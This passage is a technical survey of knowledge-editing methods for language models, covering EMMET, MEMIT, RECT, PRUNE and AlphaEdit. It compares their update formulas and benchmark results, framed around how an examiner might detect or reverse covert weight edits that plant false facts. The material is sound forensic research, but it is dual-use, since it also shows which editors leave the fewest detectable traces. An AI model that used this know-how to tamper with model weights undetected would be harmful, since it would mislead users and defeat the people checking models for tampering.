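A closer look at α brings EMMET and MEMIT closer still. If MEMIT uses αC in place of C, its update becomes

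R (I + M/α)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹/α = R (M + αI)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

which is the stabilised EMMET update. EMMET with α = 0.1 is therefore MEMIT with a tenth of the weight on preservation, and from ΔW alone no examiner could tell which of the two an editor had run. Gupta and colleagues do not state this identity, but it would explain one of their results. Both methods reached the same peak score, and EMMET needed a larger preservation weight to get there. They put this down to EMMET's stronger memorization constraint. Yet under an exact constraint the weight on C cancels out, as it does in ROME, so the weight can matter to EMMET only because of α.

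### EMMET and MEMIT in tests

Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli extended the comparison to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024). They first made 1,000 separate edits at each layer and chose layer 1, counting from zero, because it gave the best combined score. Liu and colleagues also ran both methods on GPT-J in the MetaKE paper, with α set to 0.1 and a single random seed.

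| Model | Layers edited | Batch size | Result on CounterFact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | one or several | 4 to 10,000 | almost identical | Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | one | 4 to 10,000 | MEMIT slightly better | Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | several | 4 to 10,000 | EMMET slightly better | Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | one | 16 to 4,096 | similar decline as batches grow, steepest in specificity | Yoon and colleagues |
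| Llama 3 | one | 1,024, tuned | combined score 86.49 for MEMIT, 74.23 for EMMET | Yoon and colleagues |
| GPT-J | several | 100, for 2,000 edits | efficacy 98.10 for MEMIT, 97.90 for EMMET; specificity 64.08 and 63.93 | Liu and colleagues |

The tuned Llama 3 result is the outlier. Nearly all of the gap is in specificity (73.19 for MEMIT and 53.50 for EMMET), and it probably reflects the settings. MEMIT scored 86.49 with a preservation weight of 50,000 (the paper's text gives 5e-4, evidently an error), but only about 73.5 with weights between 100 and 10,000. For EMMET, Yoon and colleagues chose a constant of zero. The EMMET formula they print contains no such constant, but if they mean α, they ran the exact constraint. MEMIT approaches that constraint as its preservation weight shrinks, which would explain why MEMIT with a low weight scores about the same as EMMET. The other EMMET settings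 fit this explanation less well, since raising the constant to 0.01 cut efficacy to 70.56 without improving specificity.

Gupta and colleagues hoped that an exact constraint would do less damage to the model's other abilities. They edited Llama 2 with five separate batches of 256 facts and tested it on sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, inference and grammatical acceptability. EMMET and MEMIT harmed the model about equally. They argue that because a key is an average over several texts and only approximates the ideal key for a fact, fitting it exactly gains little.

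For the same keys, residuals and C, exact EMMET must disturb the preserved keys at least as much as MEMIT does. MEMIT minimizes a weighted sum of preservation error and memorization error. Exact EMMET has no memorization error, so its sum consists entirely of preservation error, and this sum cannot be smaller than MEMIT's.

Yoon and colleagues also found that four successive batches of 1,024 facts gave better efficacy and generalization than one batch of 4,096, but worse specificity. This does not contradict the proof in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) that sequential and batch editing are exactly equivalent for MEMIT, because the proof applies to an editor that keeps its earlier keys by replacing C with C + KₚKₚᵀ. Fang and colleagues give MEMIT's sequential formula in this form, but the formula in the Llama 3 study has no term for earlier keys. The proof also treats keys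 and wanted values as fixed, whereas a real editor recomputes them from a model it has already changed. When the proof's conditions hold, the accumulated ΔW is the same matrix either way, so the number of batches cannot be determined from it.

### RECT keeps some entries and deletes the rest

A regulariser can also work on an update after another editor has computed it. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, introduced RECT (RElative Change in weighT) for this purpose. For every entry of the matrix it computes the relative change

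δᵢⱼ = |ΔWᵢⱼ / Wᵢⱼ|

RECT then leaves the k% of entries in ΔW with the largest δ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The recommended k is 40%. Gu and colleagues tested this setting on ROME and MEMIT with zsRE facts and found that it retained over 94% of efficacy and generalization while improving specificity. Keeping only 20% could harm the edits, and keeping a random 40% did worse than keeping the 40% that RECT selected.

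RECT is based on the idea that most of an update is minor detail and that its essential content may be sparse. In 100 single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, only 20% of entries had a relative change δ above 0.077, and 10% had one above 0.171. These figures are weaker evidence of sparsity than they seem, because δ is also large wherever the original weight is close to zero. If the entries of ΔW and W were independent and followed normal distributions centred on zero, the second threshold would be about 2.05 times the first. The measured ratio is 2.2, so dividing by small weights could account for most of the pattern even if the edit were spread evenly over the matrix.

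*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* cites better evidence for sparsity from AdaEdit, a 2025 editor. AdaEdit still edits well when it keeps only the top singular vectors of the update and the largest entries within those vectors. This trimming cannot raise the rank, because each remaining piece is still a column times a row. RECT deletes individual entries of the finished matrix, which can raise the rank.

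Gu and colleagues did not measure rank or singular values, so what follows is inferred from RECT's rule. A ROME update has rank one, but setting some of its entries to zero can raise the rank. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of ones has rank one, and changing a single entry to zero raises the rank to two because the rows are no longer multiples of each other. Let B be the matrix with ones in the positions RECT keeps and zeros elsewhere. The trimmed update is B with each row multiplied by an entry of r and each column by an entry of kᵀC⁻¹, up to a constant. If none of those entries is zero, this scaling cannot change the rank, so the trimmed update has exactly the rank of B. B depends on the irregular pattern of the base weights, so its rank should be close to the maximum, which is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. The trimmed update for a single edited fact would therefore have about 1,600 nonzero singular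 values.

One singular value would still be much larger than the rest. As a rough model, if all entries of the ROME update had the same size and RECT kept a random 40% of them, the leading singular value of a 1,600 × 6,400 update would fall to about 40% of its original value, and the next would be about a twentieth as large as the leading one. The leading component would still account for about 40% of the squared Frobenius norm. A real RECT mask also favours large entries of ΔW, so that share should be higher. For a batch, the strongest directions should still stand out, but the weakest may be indistinguishable from noise. The number of prominent singular values would then underestimate the number of facts, and the number of nonzero ones would overestimate it.

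RECT should also leave its own marks. With the 40% setting, about 6.1 million of the 10.2 million entries in an edited GPT-2 XL matrix would be identical to those in the base model, whereas a plain ROME update changes nearly all of them at full numerical precision. Among the changed entries, δ would have a sharp lower cutoff, and small base weights would be overrepresented. These marks are clearest after a single update, because each later update selects its own entries, which shrinks the untouched share and blurs the cutoff.

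The deleted entries may be recoverable. In a ROME update every row is a multiple of every other, so the four million surviving entries would normally be enough to work out the missing six million. An update for a batch of 100 facts would be harder to recover, but it might still be possible, because a rank-100 matrix of this size has 790,000 free parameters, about a fifth of the number of surviving entries. However, methods for completing low-rank matrices usually assume that the gaps are random, and RECT's gaps depend on both W and ΔW. Gu and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the deleted entries.

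Trimming also breaks any exact property of the original update. With ROME, the edited key no longer receives the full residual, and applying RECT to an AlphaEdit update would generally take ΔW out of the null space. Some edits fail as a result. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit with MEMIT's keys and values on CounterFact. Efficacy was lower with RECT than with plain MEMIT on all three models: 0.90 against 0.95 on GPT-2 XL, 0.95 against 0.97 on GPT-J, and 0.85 against 0.91 on Llama 3.

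### PRUNE compresses the largest singular values

PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing) works on singular values rather than on single entries, as RECT does. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, designed it for long series of single edits. They summed the updates that ROME and MEMIT made to Llama 2 and tracked the largest singular value of the sum. Between 10 and 200 edits, this value rose from 7.25 to 57.61 for ROME and from 7.46 to 935 for MEMIT. The condition number of the edited matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, also rose. Ma and colleagues prove that a higher condition number raises the upper bound on how far a key would have to move to keep its old value.

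That measures damage indirectly, since in a running model the key is fixed and the value changes. A simpler reason for the same remedy is that the largest singular value of ΔW is the most the update can change the output for any key of length 1, so lowering it reduces the worst-case change.

PRUNE normally acts once, after the last edit. It decomposes the accumulated ΔW into singular values σ̂ᵢ and compares each with σ_max, the largest singular value of the base matrix W. Values up to σ_max stay as they are. A larger value becomes

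σ̄ᵢ = log_α(σ̂ᵢ) − log_α(σ_max) + σ_max

Here α is the base of the logarithm and is unrelated to EMMET's constant. Ma and colleagues set it between 1.2 and e (about 2.72), depending on the model, editor and dataset. If σ_max were 10 and α were e, a singular value of 20 would become 10.7, one of 100 would become 12.3, and MEMIT's 935 would become 14.5. With α = 1.2, the 935 would become 34.9.

PRUNE's formula shrinks every value above σ_max only if σ_max × ln α is at least 1, a condition the paper does not discuss. With α = 1.2, σ_max must be about 5.5 or more. If it is lower, PRUNE would slightly enlarge the values just above σ_max.

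Ma and colleagues report condition numbers and largest singular values, but not the rank or row space of ΔW. Both follow from PRUNE's rule, which keeps all the singular vectors, keeps nonzero singular values nonzero, and preserves their order. The rank, the row space and the space of output directions therefore don't change. If 100 edits with independent keys and residuals gave ΔW 100 nonzero singular values, it still has 100 after PRUNE, with the same sharp drop after the hundredth. The update also stays dense, with no surplus of unchanged entries. PRUNE reduces the Frobenius norm when it shrinks the top singular values, whereas other editors reduce it by penalising the norm of the edited matrix directly.

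If no singular value exceeds σ_max, PRUNE does nothing, and the checkpoint is the one that plain ROME or MEMIT would have produced. This is probably the usual case for a single fact, since Ma and colleagues found individual updates to be far smaller than W. After a long series of edits, one would expect several singular values of ΔW to crowd together just above the largest singular value of the base matrix. An examiner who noticed this and knew α could undo the compression:

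σ̂ᵢ = σ_max × α^(σ̄ᵢ − σ_max)

This would restore the original ΔW up to rounding error. No experiment in the paper tests either the crowding or the reversal.

Shrinking a singular value also weakens the edit along that direction. In the example with σ_max = 10 and α = e, only 1.6% of the strongest component would remain. Ma and colleagues argue that such components are largely redundant. They imagine an editor that makes the same change N times and so adds the same ΔW N times. ROME would not do this, because it measures each residual from the current weights, so repeating an edit would change little. Still, their experiments suggest that much of the excess is not needed. After 200 ROME edits to concept definitions in Llama 2, PRUNE raised efficacy from 10.14 to 35.82 and specificity from 5.31 to 46.65.

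The effect on edit success is less consistent elsewhere. In tests by Baser and colleagues, PRUNE had higher efficacy than MEMIT on Llama 3 (0.96 against 0.91) but lower efficacy on GPT-J (0.91 against 0.97). Published scores may also come from different code. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) used the AlphaEdit codebase's version of PRUNE rather than the original release. An examiner who wants to invert the compression should therefore first find out which implementation the editor used.

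## How well does the protection hold in practice?

An examiner who can only send prompts to a model cannot measure ΔW, but may notice its side effects. If a model says the Louvre is in Rome, or fails at arithmetic that its base model can do, something has probably altered its weights. The better an editor protects other knowledge, the fewer such clues remain. Nearly all the tests below compare a model's scores before and after editing, so to use them an examiner also needs access to the base model or its scores.

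### The original AlphaEdit experiments

Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts into each model in 20 successive batches of 100. The table gives efficacy, then specificity, on CounterFact.

| Editor | Llama 3 (8B) | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 83.1 | 22.2 / 78.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 52.1 | 54.6 / 52.7 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 63.6 | 94.7 / 60.5 |
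| PRUNE | 68.3 / 49.8 | 86.2 / 53.9 | 82.1 / 53.0 |
| RECT | 66.1 / 61.4 | 98.8 / 72.2 | 92.2 / 65.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 75.5 | 99.5 / 66.4 |

A model that chose at random between the old and new objects would score about 50 on both measures. ROME's specificity is close to 50 on all three models, as are MEMIT's and PRUNE's on Llama 3.

AlphaEdit has the best figures throughout, but its specificity still falls by 21.6 points on Llama 3, 12.1 on GPT-2 XL and 7.6 on GPT-J. These losses are smaller than MEMIT's by about two fifths on Llama 3, a third on GPT-2 XL and three fifths on GPT-J. RECT, which only deletes entries from a finished update, comes within 3.3 points of AlphaEdit's specificity on GPT-J and within 1.3 on GPT-2 XL. Some loss is expected because neighbouring subjects probably have keys similar to the edited one, and the default projection removes very few directions.

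The unrelated questions in zsRE are a weaker test. On them, Llama 3's specificity score was 32.6 after editing with AlphaEdit, slightly above the unedited model's 31.9, but it fell to 18.5 after editing with MEMIT.

Fang and colleagues tested the edited Llama 3's general ability on six tasks: sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, grammatical acceptability, two kinds of inference, and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects). With AlphaEdit, the scores stayed near their original level after 3,000 edits. With the other editors, the scores were falling rapidly towards zero by 2,000 edits.

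Fang and colleagues also recorded hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits and compared them using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points in two dimensions. The two sets of points largely coincided for AlphaEdit and drifted apart for the other editors. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances, so the plots show that AlphaEdit disturbs the hidden states less than the other editors do, without showing how much less. An examiner would need access to the internals of both the original and the edited model to make these plots.

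Adding the projection P to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT raised their editing scores by 28.24% on average and their general-ability scores by 42.65%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the later finding that AlphaEdit edits about as well without P. However, switching from MEMIT's formula to AlphaEdit's also adds the ridge term, so the gains may not come from P itself.

### What the 2026 reproduction confirmed

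Suresh and Hariharan reran the released AlphaEdit code on the same three models at the same scale. On Llama 3, they obtained an efficacy of 99.25 and a specificity of 68.96 on CounterFact. Across both datasets, efficacy, generalization and specificity were within about two points of the published figures. They did not rerun the other editors, so the evidence that AlphaEdit outperforms them still comes from the original experiment.

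They could not reproduce two measures of generated text, fluency and consistency. Consistency compares what the model writes about the subject with a Wikipedia text about the new object.

| Model | Fluency, published | Fluency, rerun | Consistency, published | Consistency, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 622.5 | 569.5 | 32.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-J | 618.5 | 522.5 | 42.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 597.9 | 547.0 | 39.4 | 2.6 |

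Most of this gap probably comes from the evaluation code, because the unedited models scored just as badly in the rerun (e.g. 3.6 for consistency on Llama 3). Suresh and Hariharan suspect a text-generation function that mishandles prompts of different lengths. When they replaced it, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They left open whether the editing caused this. If it did, an examiner could spot the damage by reading a few paragraphs of output, even though every probability-based score looks normal.

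AlphaEdit transferred unevenly to newer models. These are the CounterFact results after 2,000 edits:

| Model | Efficacy | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

Suresh and Hariharan attribute the poor result on Phi-3 to the model's design, which merges several matrices that Llama models keep separate. This might lead the editor to the wrong layer or token. But even before editing, Phi-3 gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris" as the capital of France, and both probabilities were below 0.02%. With such a weak signal, the test can hardly show whether an edit worked.

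Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the hidden state. AlphaEdit's formula assumes that the output is added directly, so a change of the right size in W can change the hidden state by too much or too little. This could explain why edits fail to store new facts. It cannot explain damage to perfectly protected knowledge, because if W returns the same value for a preserved key, the rescaled value is also the same. The settings may also be a cause, since Suresh and Hariharan had to choose their own for the new models, and Gemma 2 may need a much larger ridge weight than Llama.

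### Longer runs of edits

Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits and tested the models after every thousand. They added three benchmarks: BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text; and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. These are the scores for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, on a scale from 0 to 1:

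| Edits | MMLU | Sentiment | BoolQ | HellaSwag | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The losses are modest up to 3,000 edits and severe beyond 5,000. The XSTest score of 0.33 recurs in every later row for this model and in most rows for the others. If the score averages over equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, a model that treats every request alike gets 0.33. The model may therefore have stopped distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones.

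The smaller Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, broke down much sooner. After 1,000 edits, its score had fallen from 0.54 to 0.16 on MMLU and from 0.85 to 0.33 on sentiment. After 2,000 edits, its BoolQ score was 0.07, but its efficacy on CounterFact was still 97.5. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are less informative because they scored below 0.2 on MMLU before any editing.

The CounterFact results are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48 and 50 on all four models. After 10,000, it was back at 97.8 on GPT-J and 69.4 on Llama 3. Another 5,000 edits should not repair a ruined model, and Llama 3 still scored 0.86 on sentiment and 0.84 on XSTest when its efficacy was near chance. Suresh and Hariharan mention an evaluation error as a possible explanation for GPT-J's recovery. An error in the 5,000-edit run would explain the low efficacy on all four models. The general-ability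 scores are better evidence that Llama 3 deteriorates after about 5,000 edits.

### Why long runs fail

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that edits may gradually use up the null space. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, instead blame the small changes to preserved outputs that the cutoff lets through. This leakage, measured as ‖ΔW K₀‖, kept growing over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 and often exceeded MEMIT's.

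Their own editor, BetaEdit, tests both explanations. It keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores the penalty on preserved keys that AlphaEdit dropped. It also recomputes P every 1,000 edits so that the projection removes the directions of earlier edits. Recomputing P leaves new edits less room, so BetaEdit should fail sooner if lack of room were the problem. Instead, it reached an efficacy of 73.2 on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, with an MMLU score of 57.4 out of 100. Without the restored penalty, efficacy was zero by 5,000 edits and MMLU had fallen to 10. Leakage therefore explains the failure on Llama 3 better. On GPT-J, the version without the penalty still had an efficacy of 95.9 after 5,000 edits, so the danger of dropping the penalty varies between models.

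The same experiments also cast doubt on how much better AlphaEdit is than MEMIT. Liu and colleagues gave both editors a penalty for disturbing earlier edits and inserted one fact at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new object became the most probable answer. These are the efficacy figures on CounterFact:

| Model | Edits | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
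| Llama 3 (8B) | 300 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5,000 | 0 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 5,000 | 0 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 0 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |

With this penalty, MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on two of the three models. RECT and PRUNE, which ran without the penalty, scored zero on all three after 5,000 edits. Fang and colleagues include the penalty in their formula for MEMIT, but their MEMIT had nearly collapsed on Llama 3 after 2,000 edits, so they may have left it out of their runs. If so, part of AlphaEdit's original lead came from accounting for earlier edits, not from the null space.

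Liu and colleagues explain why this memory also protects general ability. The penalty stops successive updates from piling up in directions that their keys share, which keeps the total change to the weights smaller. The experiment with BetaEdit supports this. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the version that took earlier edits into account scored 59.8 on MMLU, and the version that ignored them scored 10. The benefit disappeared when the editor took its keys from the last word of the prompt instead of the subject. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys were too similar for the penalty to keep apart.

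### Damage that editing scores miss

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with each of several methods. AlphaEdit reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 62.75% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MEMIT left it at 60.5%. Edit success stayed at 100%, and the answers to neighbouring questions looked normal. Anand used the published settings but estimated C from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have contributed to the collapse.

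Yang and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit on the same model for 1,000 edits and reported an efficacy of 100 and a specificity of 66.4. They tested general ability only on Llama 3, so their result does not contradict Anand's. Suresh and Hariharan also did not test the general ability of Qwen2.5, the newer model on which AlphaEdit had looked best. Without such tests, a model with excellent editing scores may still be badly damaged.

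High specificity can also mislead because a failed edit does little harm. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, RECT had a specificity of 70.1, close to AlphaEdit's 73.3, but its efficacy was only 33.9, compared with AlphaEdit's 99.8. Specificity also depends on the dataset. On Olmo 3, AlphaEdit's specificity was 72.8 on CounterFact but 33.4 on Ripple, which tests how an edit affects related facts.

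Anand's main experiment found a subtler side effect, which is that editing made the model worse at judging when to rely on a document. For 174 facts that nobody had edited, Anand gave the model a document contradicting the answer it had learned and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. The unedited model's preference varied widely from fact to fact. MEMIT reduced this spread by 38% when the document stated a false claim plainly, whereas random changes of the same size in the same layers reduced it by 2%. When the model had to answer from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents, editing lowered its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.4%.

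An examiner who can query both models could look for this effect when ordinary benchmarks show little. The effect would not prove that a knowledge editor was used, because gentle fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a low-rank addition to the weights, also reduced the spread, by 36%. AlphaEdit reduced it by 47%, but in a model that was already scoring at chance on MMLU. Whether AlphaEdit causes the effect in an otherwise undamaged model has not been tested.

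### One edit, a hundred or several thousand

A general benchmark can almost never detect a single edit. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a model that answers 63% correctly has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and changing one fact is unlikely to move the score that far. Many researchers use smaller samples. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 1/400, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a sampling error of about 2.4 points, larger than the drop in score after 1,000 MEMIT edits.

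Questions about neighbouring subjects are a more sensitive test, but still a weak one. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL lowered specificity by 2.7 points on average, or about one lost answer for every four edits if each is tested with ten neighbouring prompts. Asking about the edited fact itself would work better, because the edit is meant to produce the new answer and none of the constraints hides it, but the examiner has to guess which fact to ask about.

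After about a hundred edits, how much ability a model keeps depends on the editor. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical knowledge editing, applied 100 edits in sequence. Llama models edited with MEMIT scored zero on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems, while those edited with AlphaEdit kept most of their abilities. Any benchmark would therefore reveal the damage to the MEMIT models, but the AlphaEdit models could easily pass.

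The side effects can be small even after 300 edits. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the unedited model correctly answered 22.3% of questions about neighbours of the edited subjects. The share fell to 21.5% with MEMIT, 20.2% with EMMET, 19.4% with AlphaEdit, 17.5% with PRUNE and 17.0% with RECT. An examiner who didn't know which subjects had been edited couldn't target their neighbours, so they would probably see a smaller difference.

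After several thousand edits, some benchmarks show the damage much better than others. The larger Llama 3 scored 0.61 on MMLU before 3,000 AlphaEdit edits and 0.60 after, so the edits would not have been apparent from MMLU. Tests of mathematics and programming are more likely to reveal them. Kwon and colleagues found that these abilities collapsed far sooner than general language ability as edits to OLMo-2 accumulated. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, Yang and colleagues saw noticeable drops on HumanEval, which tests programming, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. However, HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so its sampling error can approach four points.

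After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 failed nearly every test. An examiner could hardly miss the damage but would find it harder to trace to an editor, because fine-tuning can cause similar damage. In Anand's tests on Mistral, a different model with 7 billion weights, MMLU accuracy was 24.25% after 1,000 MEMIT edits and 21.25% after aggressive LoRA fine-tuning on the same facts.

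## Do these methods make the weight difference smaller?

A method that protects other knowledge does not necessarily change the weights less. ROME's use of C and AlphaEdit's projection P both limit the disturbance, ‖ΔW K₀‖, which is the change in the outputs for preserved keys. The size of the update is a different quantity, ‖ΔW‖. Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of C and c₁, c₂, … their eigenvalues, and write |x| for the length of a vector x. Then

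‖ΔW K₀‖² = Σ cᵢ |ΔW uᵢ|²

‖ΔW‖² = Σ |ΔW uᵢ|²

Both sums add up how strongly the update acts along each eigenvector, but the first weights each direction by how heavily ordinary text uses it. A small update along heavily used directions can therefore cause more disturbance than a large update along seldom-used ones.

An examiner needs both the base model and the edited checkpoint to compute ‖ΔW‖. With both, the examiner can detect even a tiny change to a matrix, so the size of an edit matters mainly when rounding or later training might hide it.

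### The smallest update for one fact

Suppose an editor must deliver the whole residual for a single key, so that ΔW k = r. No matrix can lengthen a vector by a factor greater than its Frobenius norm, so |r| ≤ ‖ΔW‖ |k|, and therefore

‖ΔW‖ ≥ |r| / |k|

The update r kᵀ / |k|² reaches this minimum. It uses no information about ordinary text.

AlphaEdit's update has the form ΔP. Because P² = P, it responds to k exactly as it responds to Pk, and the same argument gives

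‖ΔW‖ ≥ |r| / |Pk|

AlphaEdit reaches this bound if the ridge term is negligible. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the bound is at least |r| / |k|. For a batch, the smallest exact update has squared norm tr(R(KᵀPK)⁻¹Rᵀ), which is also lowest when P removes nothing.

ROME's formula gives an update of size

‖ΔW‖ = |r| |C⁻¹k| / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This equals the minimum |r| / |k| only if C⁻¹k points in the same direction as k. Kwon and colleagues describe the problem behind these editors as a "constrained minimum-norm problem", but that norm is weighted by C, so it measures the disturbance, not the Frobenius norm.

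Three small examples show how the sizes can differ. In each, |r| = 1, C is diagonal, and P removes the first direction. Each cell gives the norm of the update, then the disturbance.

| Diagonal of C | Key k | Smallest possible update | ROME | Projected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.01 | (1, 1) | 0.707 / 0.502 | 0.990 / 0.0995 | 1.000 / 0.100 |
| 1, 0.01 | (10, 1) | 0.0995 / 0.0990 | 0.50 / 0.0707 | 1.00 / 0.100 |
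| 1, 0.01, 0.0001 | (1, 1, 0.1) | 0.705 / 0.500 | 5.00 / 0.0705 | 0.995 / 0.0990 |

In the first example, ROME's update and the projected update are almost the same size. In the second, most of the key lies along the direction that P removes, so the projected update has to produce the whole residual from the rest of the key and is twice as large as ROME's. In the third, ROME's update is larger. ROME puts most of it into the third direction because ordinary text hardly uses that direction, but the key has only a small component there, so the weights have to be large. The projected update is smaller because it is solved for within the allowed directions. If the finished ROME update were simply multiplied by P, its norm would still be 5.00.

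ROME causes the least disturbance in all three examples because it minimises ‖ΔW K₀‖ among exact updates, so an exact projected update can at best equal it. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit often disturbed preserved outputs more than MEMIT did. It also agrees with the results of 1,000 separate single edits to Llama 3 in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, where MEMIT and AlphaEdit had nearly equal efficacy (98.2 and 98.0) but MEMIT had slightly higher specificity (88.7 against 86.7).

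Which example a real model resembles depends on its keys. If the few dozen directions that P removes in Llama 3 hold little of an edited key's length, AlphaEdit's update is close to the smallest possible and ROME's is probably larger. If they hold most of it, AlphaEdit's could be the larger one. The ratio of ROME's norm to that of the projected update is

|C⁻¹k| |Pk| / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The residual cancels in this ratio, so anyone with C and a few hundred keys could compute it without making any edits. Published measurements of the ratio, or of single-edit norms at equal fit, are hard to find. The experiment with 1,000 single edits would have been a good opportunity to measure either, but the published results include only scores.

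### Comparing updates at equal fit

An editor can make its update smaller by delivering less of the edit. In the first example, a ridge weight of 1 makes AlphaEdit deliver half of the residual, and the norm of its update falls from 1.000 to 0.500. ROME's update has a norm of 0.990, and scaled down to the same fit it would have a norm of 0.495, so AlphaEdit's update is no smaller than ROME's at the same fit.

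For a single fact, dividing the norm by the fit corrects for this. MEMIT's update then has exactly the same size as ROME's, because the two point in the same direction.

Comparing updates at equal fit makes RECT look worse. Suppose it kept a random 40% of the entries of a ROME update. The norm would fall to about 63% of its original value (the square root of 0.4), but the fit would fall to about 40%. Scaled up to match the original's fit, the trimmed update would have about 1.6 times the original's norm. RECT favours large entries, so both percentages should be higher and the increase in norm is probably smaller.

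AlphaEdit's ridge term may do more than its projection to keep updates small. MEMIT penalizes movement along a direction in proportion to how much ordinary text uses it. At the usual setting, the penalty weight is 15,000 times the average squared component of the preserved keys along that direction. AlphaEdit applies the same penalty weight along every direction that P retains, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives its default as 10. MEMIT's penalty is therefore weaker than AlphaEdit's wherever the average squared component is below about 0.0007. In the least-used directions it can be close to zero, so MEMIT's update can become very large there. This is consistent with the tests by Yang and colleagues, in which the ridge weight determined whether ΔW stayed bounded.

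*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* presents AlphaEdit as the limit of MEMIT as the preservation weight goes to infinity. The proof requires an exact null space, which probably doesn't exist when the text sample is large. Without one, raising the preservation weight would shrink both MEMIT's update and its fit to zero, and the limit would not give AlphaEdit's formula.

### Measured norms after thousands of edits

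Most published measurements are of the norm of the edited matrix, not of ΔW. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used EMMET in place of ROME. In layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, the norm rose to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to twice that value with AlphaEdit. They also plot the norm's growth with EMMET but don't give a number for it.

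These ratios limit the size of ΔW, because ‖ΔW‖ must lie between ‖W′‖ − ‖W‖ and ‖W′‖ + ‖W‖, where W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one. AlphaEdit's accumulated ΔW therefore has between one and three times the norm of the original matrix, and MEMIT's has at least nine times. AlphaEdit's total change is thus at most a third as large as MEMIT's.

However, AlphaEdit's edits were more successful, with a final efficacy of 72.7, while MEMIT ended at 49.7, which is chance level. The comparison also can't separate the effects of AlphaEdit's projection, ridge term and penalty for disturbing earlier edits, since the MEMIT formula in the study has none of them.

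*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* comes closer to separating these causes. Its experiments ran MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit for 10,000 edits, one fact at a time, with and without the penalty for earlier edits. They tracked the edited matrix, ΔW and the disturbance on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. Without the penalty, norms grew rapidly and language understanding broke down within a few hundred edits, even with AlphaEdit's projection and ridge term. The penalty made the norms grow much more slowly. A variant of MEMIT designed to give the same result as editing all the facts in one batch produced the smallest ΔW and disturbance, without a null-space projection. Over long runs, how an editor handles its earlier edits therefore seems to affect the size of ΔW more than the projection does.

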